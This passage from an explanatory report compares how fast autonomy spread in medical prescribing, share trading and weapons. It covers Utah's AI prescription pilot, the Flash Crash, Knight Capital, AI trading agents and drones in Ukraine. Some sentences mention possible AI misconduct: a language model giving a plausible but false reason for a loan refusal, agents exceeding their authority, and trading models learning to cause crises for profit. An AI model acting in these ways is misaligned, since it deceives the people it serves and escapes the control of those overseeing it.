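Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after the state had signed it. In April, 11 of its 14 members asked for the program's suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state kept it running, answering in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It later set up a joint working group with the board. In July the program's five overseers were all AI specialists, and none was a doctor, according to Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

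Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the licensing board, often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months. "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now," he said. Critics in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, object that thyroid and heart failure drugs on the list require blood tests for safe use, and that nothing public shows the AI has access to the results. It can ask whether the patient had the test, but a patient may not know what the result means.

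Doctronic replies that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, which is a fair point about the standard the AI has to meet. In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) on whether to require access to patients' health records, the state likewise compared the benefits of access with what doctors usually know when they renew a prescription. But doctors can at least look up their own patients' records, and they probably remember some of the patients.

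The critics also worry about who is responsible for a mistake. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). But its terms of service limit damages and require private arbitration for disputes, so an injured patient may struggle to use the remedies the state preserved. The maker of IDx-DR took on liability to win doctors' confidence. Doctronic needs that confidence less because it sells directly to patients.

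Most of the evidence about the program has come from Doctronic, and Cruise's collapse showed that a regulator relying on a company's evidence has to be able to trust the company. After about three months, the state's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, that outside testers had found weaknesses a malicious user might exploit, and that there was no robust evidence yet of benefits. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing Doctronic's results for the state.

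By October 2026, Utah had expanded the experiment to four pilots, and the state's two best-known health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026). One pilot lets an AI issue first prescriptions for acne, though doctors must review every case (KLIF, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026). Another covers physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

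### What sets the pace

The FDA clears a medical device for a stated use, which resembles a car's operational design domain but is usually much narrower. IDx-DR is cleared to detect one disease, in adults 22 or older who have diabetes and have not already been diagnosed with that disease. In the trial, 11 people had signs that can indicate glaucoma, and the software gave six of them a negative result because it doesn't test for glaucoma. A narrow claim is quick to test, and later companies often have an easier path because they can show that their product is equivalent to one already on the market. But a hospital that wanted to automate a radiologist's whole job would need hundreds of such products. Safety rules also generally prevent a cleared product from continuing to change itself during use, which limits what it can learn from patients.

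States decide who may practice medicine, whether or not a device has been cleared. Doctronic needed Utah to waive its licensing rules and would need similar permission in other states. It has talked to regulators in Arizona. As with driverless taxis, a company can begin in the most willing state, and success there may persuade other states.

Patient outcomes also take longer to measure than crashes. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* points out that most studies of AI eye screening measure accuracy instead of whether patients kept their sight. A Swedish trial that used AI to help radiologists screen for breast cancer finished enrolling more than 100,000 women in 2022. Its results on time saved came out in 2023, but its results on cancers that appeared between screenings came out only in 2026. Software companies may release several new versions before such a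 trial ends, and insurers have less reason to pay until it does.

| Milestone | Diabetic eye screening | Normal chest X-rays | Prescription renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing demonstration | 2017, IDx-DR trial completed | 2023, Danish study | Disputed |
| No human standing by | 2018, FDA authorization | 2022, European approval | Not reached by summer 2026 |
| Routine service | 2021, billing code | Unclear | Not reached |
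| Large share | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

AI eye screening went from demonstration to routine service in four years, or in one if routine service began when the FDA let clinics buy the system. Self-driving cars took thirteen years. The comparison makes medicine look slightly faster than it was, because Abràmoff had worked on the algorithm for almost two decades before the trial, whereas Google started its car project two years after the Urban Challenge. Eight years after authorization, AI still does not perform a large share of eye screening, and at the rates of use recorded up to 2023, reaching that point would take many more years.

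## Finance: autonomy first, rules after the accidents

IDx-DR needed federal authorization before any American clinic could use it, but no official examines a share-trading program before a firm starts using it. The firm itself must register as a broker or trade through one. Trading is therefore a good guide to how quickly machines start working alone when nobody has to approve them first.

In algorithmic trading, a person sets a goal and some limits, and software decides the timing, price and size of each order. Gensler (2010), then chair of the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), described to the Senate how a pension fund might use it for a large trade. The fund chooses a time period, a maximum share of the market's volume, and how much of the order other traders can see, then clicks "OK". The algorithm splits the order into many small ones and sends them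 without human help. High-frequency trading firms use faster programs to trade with their own money and try to hold almost nothing overnight.

Staff can watch a trading program and shut it down, but they can't check orders it sends within thousandths of a second. The program therefore has no human standing by in any useful sense, even with staff present.

### From trading floors to computers

The trader Thomas Peterffy was running an automatic trading system by 1987. By his own account, he wired a computer into a terminal for Nasdaq, an electronic stock market. Nasdaq insisted that orders go in through the keyboard, so he built a machine with rubber fingers to press the keys.

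For most of the next two decades, marketplaces held automation back more than software did. In 1997 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) introduced the E-mini, an electronic-only contract on the S&P 500 share index. The Brattle Group's *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2011) dates the rise of high-frequency trading from 1998, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, wrote rules for electronic rivals to the exchanges.

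According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), trading in Nasdaq stocks had by then been highly automated for more than a decade. Stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) traded mainly by hand until October 2006. Other markets had to respect prices quoted on the NYSE floor, even though a person there might take several seconds to honor them. The SEC ended that protection for manual quotes in a 2005 reform, and the NYSE automated soon afterwards.

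| NYSE-listed stocks | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for the NYSE to execute a small order | 10.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Trades per day | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |
| Share of volume that traded on the NYSE itself | 79.1% | 25.1% |

According to The Brattle Group, high-frequency firms accounted for less than 10 percent of US share trading around 2000 and over 70 percent in 2011. In January 2010 the SEC put typical estimates at 50 percent or higher, and the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) gives roughly 55 percent. The apparent fall from Brattle's 2011 figure may partly reflect the lack of an agreed definition of high-frequency trading. These figures exclude the algorithms that pension funds and other investors use, so computers were almost certainly placing most orders by 2010.

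Automation also made trading cheaper. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld studied the NYSE's switch in early 2003 from quotes that staff entered by hand to automatic ones. The gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, especially for large companies. The NYSE made the switch a few stocks at a time, so the researchers could separate its effect from other changes in the market.

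### The Flash Crash, May 6, 2010

On an already nervous afternoon in 2010, several kinds of trading program together caused American share prices to collapse and recover in 36 minutes. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official account by CFTC and SEC staff:

- At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in its shares. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.
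- High-frequency firms and other traders bought many of the contracts at first. By 2:45:28, fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained, less than 1 percent of the level that morning.
- At that moment, a CME safety system paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to rise.
- Many individual stocks and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40.
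- By 3:08, most prices were back to normal.

The fund company's algorithm sold faster as other people traded more. High volume usually means plenty of buyers, but that afternoon much of it came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth. According to a review by the industry association SIFMA (2020), the early buyers sold only about 2,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, while some 140,000 changed hands. Because the algorithm's target was 9 percent of trading volume, that much trading would lead it to sell up to 12,600 more contracts. It kept selling until 2:51, six minutes after the market had turned, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

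Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade over four days, including the account behind each. They concluded that high-frequency firms didn't cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could. According to Encyclopedia.pub, American prosecutors in 2015 charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who had placed thousands of E-mini orders that he planned to cancel. Sarao later pleaded guilty, but researchers dispute how much those orders contributed to the crash.

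CME Group (2010) credited its five-second pause with giving buyers time to return. Exchanges could already halt the whole stock market, but only if the Dow Jones index fell at least 10 percent, and it had fallen about 9 percent. Regulators later changed the first trigger to a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500, and falls of that size halted trading four times in March 2020.

Individual stocks got circuit breakers within weeks of the crash. Since 2013, a stock has generally had to trade within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies, the band is normally 5 percent either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. But on August 24, 2015, exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 of these halts, and many funds still traded far from the value of the shares they held.

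### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the company's failure through nine years of small mistakes:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in its order router, the software that sends orders to exchanges. It left the code on its servers.
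2. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that counted completed shares and told Power Peg when to stop. Nobody retested Power Peg.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for an NYSE program and reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work.
4. On August 1, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them.
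5. The market opened at 9:30. Orders reaching the eighth server activated Power Peg, which kept buying and selling because nothing told it that the orders were complete.
6. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the other seven servers. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own, and it lost more than $460 million. The account holding these positions had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop the orders.

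The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, already required automatic limits. The SEC proposed it in January 2010, before the Flash Crash, adopted it that November, and required brokers to start complying in July 2011. Brokers must have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits, review those controls every year, and have the chief executive certify them.

Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 the firm lost nearly $7.5 million after it accidentally used test data to generate real quotes. It fixed that problem but didn't look for similar ones. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013), which was less than 3 percent of what the router accident had cost.

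Prior approval, of the kind California requires for driverless cars, might have exposed the missing financial limits, but it would have been much less likely to catch a file missing from one server days before launch. The SEC suggested a simpler safeguard, which was to have a second technician check the installation.

The European Union went further in 2018, with rules that require firms to test their algorithms before use, have a kill switch that cancels all outstanding orders at once, and tell regulators that they trade by algorithm. Firms still don't need approval for each algorithm. A kill switch depends on somebody deciding to use it, and Knight's technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect the router.

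### Why trading programs could spread without permits

Trading errors cost money rather than lives, and most of the money usually belongs to the firm that made the error. Outside investors had to rescue Knight within days, and it merged with a rival the following year. That gave every other trading firm a strong reason to check its own systems. But Knight's orders also made up more than half the trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10 percent, so some other investors paid too much or sold for too little.

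Exchanges can undo some mistakes. After the Flash Crash, they canceled trades at prices 60 percent or more above or below earlier prices. CME Group asked for uniform standards set in advance, because traders hadn't known which trades would be canceled. Regulators adopted clearer standards, and under them the NYSE canceled Knight Capital's trades in only six stocks.

Trading firms also get feedback quickly. A busy program can send a million orders in a day. If it makes no errors and each order is an independent test, then by the 3/n rule its error rate is probably at most three in a million. But a million orders on a calm day are weak evidence of how it will perform in a crash, and days like May 6, 2010, come only a few times a decade. Trading firms can therefore add nines of reliability quickly in ordinary conditions but much more slowly in rare ones. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic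 Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) similarly found that algorithms had improved markets in normal times but that some kinds could make periods of stress worse.

### Advice and lending

A firm trading its own money has no customer to look after. But in the United States, an investment adviser has a legal duty to act in the client's interest, and a lender that refuses someone credit must be able to give specific reasons. These duties allow automation but favor simple products and models.

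Betterment, an early "robo-adviser", opened to the public in 2010. Customers answer questions about their goals, and software chooses a mix of funds and rebalances it. The company had to register as an adviser but didn't need the SEC to approve its software. Robo-advisers still handle at most a few percent of the more than $100 trillion that registered American advisers manage. Lenders have used software to approve loans since the 1990s, helped by scoring models simple enough to show why an applicant failed. A language model, however, can write a convincing reason for refusing a loan even when that reason had nothing to do with its decision.

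### AI agents that trade, advise and pay

The programs behind the Flash Crash and Knight's loss could do little except buy and sell. An agent built on a language model can also read the news, devise a strategy and follow instructions in plain English, so its mistakes are harder to anticipate.

In May 2026 the brokerage Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its trading system. More than 150,000 had opened accounts for this by late September, according to Robinhood (2026). The company then announced agents built into its app, which can trade only with money the customer puts in a separate account. The customer must approve each trade by default but can turn that setting off. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that all of the roughly 29 million customers would get access that week, while Robinhood said only that the agents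 were "coming soon" to eligible Americans.

Roberts also wrote that agents were transacting almost 30 million times a day. Robinhood's announcement describes these as uses of its tools, which include tools for looking up market data. Accounts average about 200 uses a day, so most are probably not trades.

Robinhood says that hosting an agent isn't financial advice, and compares an agent's suggestions to those from the internet or a friend. If regulators agree, the company avoids an adviser's duties. Roberts says it is unclear who would be liable if an agent went wrong. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have asked the SEC for its view, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

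American regulators have so far relied mostly on existing rules. In December 2025, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, warned that AI agents might act without human validation or exceed their authority (Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). It issued no new rules with the warning (GRC Report, *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk, & Market Integrity*). Some brokers were already considering agents that would devise strategies and place orders (InvestmentNews, *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*). A year later, FINRA told firms to tighten their controls on AI (Almazora, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, 2026).

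The SEC official in charge of investment management told advisers in October 2026 not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). For now, advisers have good reason to keep a person involved, since Misra (2026), in *5 acute AI compliance risks advisors face*, recommends human review for many of the legal risks.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it didn't plan special rules for AI, and it began letting firms try AI in live markets with its support. The Bank of England was more concerned about the financial system as a whole. That April, its Financial Policy Committee warned that trading systems built on similar models might all react the same way in a crisis. The algorithm that sold E-minis in 2010 could worsen a crash, but it couldn't learn that crashes might be profitable. The committee said a model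 might learn that crises are profitable and act to cause them.

Agents have started to make payments too. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard announced systems that let agents buy things with a customer's card. Google published a protocol in which the customer signs a digital mandate stating what the agent may buy. American law limits bank customers' losses from unauthorized transfers, but generally not from transfers by someone they gave access to. Customers whose agents buy the wrong thing may therefore have less protection than victims of card theft.

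### Dating the milestones

| Milestone | Trading US shares | Robo-advice | Language-model trading agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing demonstration | 1987, Peterffy's machine | 2010, Betterment | Unclear |
| No human standing by | 1987 | 2010 | 2026, Robinhood |
| Routine service | By about 2000 | 2010 | 2026, Robinhood |
| Large share | By 2010 | Not reached | Not reached |

Peterffy didn't need anyone's approval to move from a demonstration to live trading. Automated trading still took up to 13 years to become routine, about as long as driverless taxis, and 23 years to account for most of the market. One could also date routine service to 1987, since Peterffy's machine traded for profit from the start. Even by that dating, automated trading was slow to gain a large share of the market, because exchanges had to replace their trading floors and the SEC had to stop protecting manual quotes.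 After the NYSE automated in 2006, high-frequency firms took little more than three years to reach about half of all US share trading.

Robinhood's customers can let an agent trade alone, though no one has yet shown that such agents invest well. The number of accounts indicates how many people want to try the agents, but it doesn't measure whether the agents make money.

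## Defense: where the buyer is also the regulator

Armed forces, like trading firms, let machines act alone decades ago without needing an outside regulator's approval. In 1980 the US Navy fitted an aircraft carrier with the first Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Once the crew switches it to automatic, its computer tracks fast objects approaching the ship, identifies which are threats, and fires. A missile flying at 300 meters per second covers the last 1,500 meters in five seconds, which is too little time for a sailor to aim a gun.

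The Israeli Harpy, a drone with a warhead, has attacked targets with even less human involvement since the early 1990s. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that waits in the air for a target. The Harpy circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into the radar. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

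Both weapons have a very small operational design domain, and neither has to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Phalanx defends the space around one ship, and almost anything that flies at the ship that fast is a missile. Harpy attacks only sources of radar signals in an area its operators have picked.

### Supervised and unsupervised attacks

The Pentagon classifies weapons by what the human does, much as SAE classifies cars. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to attack only targets that a person has selected, even if it steers itself to them. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has switched it on. It is supervised if an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage, and otherwise unsupervised. Phalanx is supervised, but the original Harpy was not, because operators had no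 way to call it off.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on how an army uses it as well as on what it can do. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission while an operator only watches. But according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to approve each attack, which makes the drone semi-autonomous in practice.

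Supervision can fail even when the operator is paying attention. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. It also noted the many chances for error, with up to 60 batteries and some 41,000 flights. If every battery had seen every flight, there would have been two mistakes in about 2.5 million encounters, a reliability of about 99.9999%. The true number of encounters was smaller, but even a very low error rate can lead to deaths when a weapon tracks that many friendly aircraft.

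Leaving the automation off can also be deadly. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship had a Phalanx, but the crew had left it on standby.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three to approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", though many people believe it does one or the other.

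Some weapons need only the ordinary reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects and not people;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

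Phalanx is therefore exempt. An American version of the Harpy would need senior review, because choosing a type of target, such as a particular model of tank, doesn't count as selecting a specific group of targets. The directive doesn't apply at all to mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles. Michael Horowitz, the official then in charge of the policy, told reporters that it also excludes science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense.

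The reviewers check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask for instructions. They also consider the risk to people and things that aren't targets, tests under realistic conditions that include enemy countermeasures, and whether engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it doesn't work as intended. Lawyers also review the weapon. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or environment requires a new review. Unlike the guidance for airliners, the directive sets no maximum failure rate. It leaves minimum reliability standards to the Pentagon's research office.

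All these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that a person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but doesn't have to control it manually and may then let it find its own targets. The American government has said that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgment varies by weapon and situation.

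In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks nearby, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the targets a person selected, and who would be responsible for a mistake.

The rules may soon loosen. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell on September 3, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a rushed revision could shorten testing and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an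 incident so that allies would close their bases to American forces.

### A permit from your own department

The officials who review an American autonomous weapon work for the department that wants to use it, whereas California's DMV doesn't run taxis and the FAA doesn't sell aircraft. Their superiors can also change the rules or waive them. The deputy secretary of defense, for example, may waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". In November 2026 Hegseth issued guidance to reform the department's lengthy approval process for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

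The public can't check the results either, whereas anyone can download Waymo's crash list. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems. The secrecy has a reasonable justification, since a published list of failures would show an enemy how to cause more. But it also means outsiders can't tell whether the review is strict, lenient or rarely used.

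Congress sees somewhat more, because it requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until 2029, and notice of any waiver. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would write the review process into statute and create a record of failures and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would also require the Pentagon's testing office to check that the weapons work against a realistic enemy. The administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

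Like a trading firm, an army has its own reason to want reliable software, because a faulty weapon can kill its troops. That motive is weaker when the people at risk are foreign civilians, who have no vote and little chance of winning compensation.

### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine made autonomy much more valuable. Pilots steer most of the small attack drones there by watching video from onboard cameras. Jamming can cut the radio link, and so can hills and buildings as a drone descends toward its target. In War on the Rocks, a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote Directive 3000.09 cites this jamming as a reason the military needs weapons with AI.

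Ukrainian companies responded by automating roughly the last few hundred meters to a kilometer of the flight. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target and marks it on the screen. A computer on the drone then tracks the target in the camera image and steers the drone into it, even without a signal. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators also chose the targets, and the drones could finish the attack if they lost contact. All of these systems are semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition.

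The best-known figures on whether autonomous navigation works come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), in which Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported that it raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. If each drone succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n drones destroys the target is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 90 percent chance, a commander would need 15 drones if p is 15 percent but only two if p is 75 percent.

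These percentages may be unreliable. The flight records behind them aren't public, and both the companies that sell the guidance and the units that want more of it benefit from high numbers. Pilots may also save the better drones for clearer targets. The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the starting point. Watling and Reynolds of RUSI, a British defense institute, wrote in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's piloted drones failed to reach their targets, so 20 to 40 percent did. From that baseline, the guidance would make drones roughly two to four times as effective, compared with about four to eight times on Bondar's figures. The two sources may also define success differently.

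Even 80 percent is less than one nine of reliability. An army can accept that because a miss usually loses only a cheap drone, and it can send another. The hit rate doesn't measure how often drones attack the wrong person or vehicle, which is a more serious error than missing. Sending more drones makes that error more likely. If each drone had a 1 percent chance of hitting a bystander, 15 drones would have a 14 percent chance of hitting at least one. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often drones attack the wrong target.

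AI guidance was also still rare in 2025. That July the software company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million piloted attack drones in 2025, so those kits would have equipped fewer than one in a hundred, though other companies made similar ones. Both armies were also avoiding jamming in a simpler way, by connecting drones to their pilots with many kilometers of thin optical fiber, which no jammer can block.

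### Drones that choose their own targets

A few reports describe drones attacking without a person choosing the target, and each depends on an interested party's account. A 2021 United Nations report suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating forces in Libya without a data link, but the manufacturer disputes that they were autonomous. In February 2025 Russia deployed a drone called the V2U, which can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator, though that description comes largely from Ukrainian intelligence.

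The clearest case of AI acting alone in defense is a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in about late 2024. Ten drones flew into a field and killed at least two soldiers, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drone maker who described the test, said AI had identified the targets and that "everything will be dead" in the area the operators select. His account supports the claim that the drones could kill without further orders, but gives no evidence that they could have spared a civilian in the same field. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also attributes the deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 to weapons of this kind.

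### American targets, mostly missed

The American military has repeatedly overestimated how fast it would adopt uncrewed weapons without a war of its own to speed adoption. In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of deep-strike aircraft would be uncrewed by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The military missed both targets by a wide margin, although DARPA held its 2004 desert race partly to help meet the ground vehicle goal.

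Autonomous military aircraft looked promising. In 2013 the Navy's experimental X-47B landed itself on an aircraft carrier, but the Navy then dropped its plan for an uncrewed attack jet and ordered a refueling drone instead. In 2023 an AI program flew a modified F-16, with safety pilots aboard, in practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. The Air Force's first two designs for uncrewed jets to accompany its fighters didn't fly until August and October 2025. The Air Force planned to have such aircraft ready for combat by the end of the decade.

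Replicator was a more urgent attempt. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that the program faced immense technological and personnel challenges. By the deadline, the military had hundreds of the systems instead of thousands. One of the program's first purchases was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition whose operator chooses the target, so the shortfall probably had more to do with buying and manufacturing than with autonomy.

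The Pentagon has since reorganized several times. A Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over from Replicator, and in July 2026 Hegseth created a post for a manager of uncrewed systems who reports directly to senior leaders (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On September 30 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the scattered drone programs together. A memo of November 30 sets a target of October 1, 2027, for the command to begin operating (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorize a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. Opening the headquarters on schedule wouldn't show that any weapon can safely work alone.

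### Limits from outside

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a UN convention on conventional weapons that makes decisions by consensus. In 2023 the United Nations called for a binding treaty by 2026. At a session that ended in March 2026, several states wanted to require "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), but delegations remained sharply divided.

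On November 21, 2026, governments agreed to start drafting U.N. rules on autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to produce a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Any international limits are therefore unlikely to affect weapons before late 2028, and a country may be able to avoid them.

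A supplier can also refuse certain uses of its product. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, which had a defense contract worth up to $200 million, refused to allow mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might prove critical to national defense but that current models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred defense contractors from working with it.

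Anthropic sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026, accepting the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A California court had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation. The June presidential memorandum goes further and orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on.

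Waymo signaled confidence in its cars by removing the safety drivers, but in this dispute the developer said its product wasn't ready and the customer punished it for saying so. The effect on weapons may be small for now. The Pentagon isn't publicly known to use any large AI model inside an autonomous weapon, and the drones in Ukraine rely on much smaller image-recognition programs.

### Dating the milestones

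| Milestone | Ship defense (Phalanx) | Radar-hunting drones (Harpy) | Drones that recognize targets by camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing demonstration | 1977, trials on a US destroyer | Unclear | Unclear |
| No human standing by | 1980, if a few seconds is too short to intervene | Early 1990s | About 2024, test near Bakhmut |
| Routine service | 1980 | Early 1990s | Unclear |
| Large share | 1980s, on US warships | Not reached | Not reached |

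Phalanx went from demonstration to routine service in three years, or seven if counted from an earlier prototype that the Navy tried at sea in 1973. The date it reached "no human standing by" is debatable, because an operator can stop the gun. If that operator counts as standing by, Phalanx has still not reached the milestone after 46 years of service.

If the disputed UN account of events in Libya is right, camera-guided drones reached the second milestone as early as 2020. Russia's V2U may already be in routine use, but confirming that would require knowing how often it attacks without an operator. The Bakhmut test had no published success criteria, so it shows only that somebody was willing to launch such drones, which in war can happen before anyone has shown that they work.

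## Where the five domains match and where they differ

The table below compares the cars' lags, in years from demonstration, with those of seven systems from the other four domains. A plus sign marks a lag that has not ended as of late 2026. The last column recalculates the lag to routine service using other defensible dates.

| System | Demonstration | Years to no human standing by | Years to routine service | Years to a large share | Routine service on other dates |
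|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 2007 | 10 | 13 | 19+ | 11 to 19 |
| Airliners | 2020 | 6+ | 6+ | 6+ | 79+ |
| Small passenger aircraft (EHang) | 2018 | 7 | 8+ | 8+ | |
| Delivery drones | 2014 | 2 | 2 | 12+ | 9 in the United States |
| Diabetic eye screening | 2017 | 1 | 4 | 9+ | 1 |
| Share trading | 1987 | 0 | up to 13 | 23 | 0 |
| Robo-advice | 2010 | 0 | 0 | 16+ | |
| Ship defense (Phalanx) | 1977 | 3 | 3 | 3 to 12 | 7 |

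Four of the eight reached routine service within four years. The other four have taken at least six, and two of them are not there yet. Whenever those two reach it, if they ever do, the median will fall between 5 and 8.5 years, so the cars were slow compared with this group. Gaining a large share of a field takes much longer. Only share trading and Phalanx have done so, and robo-advice is still a small part of its field after 16 years of service.

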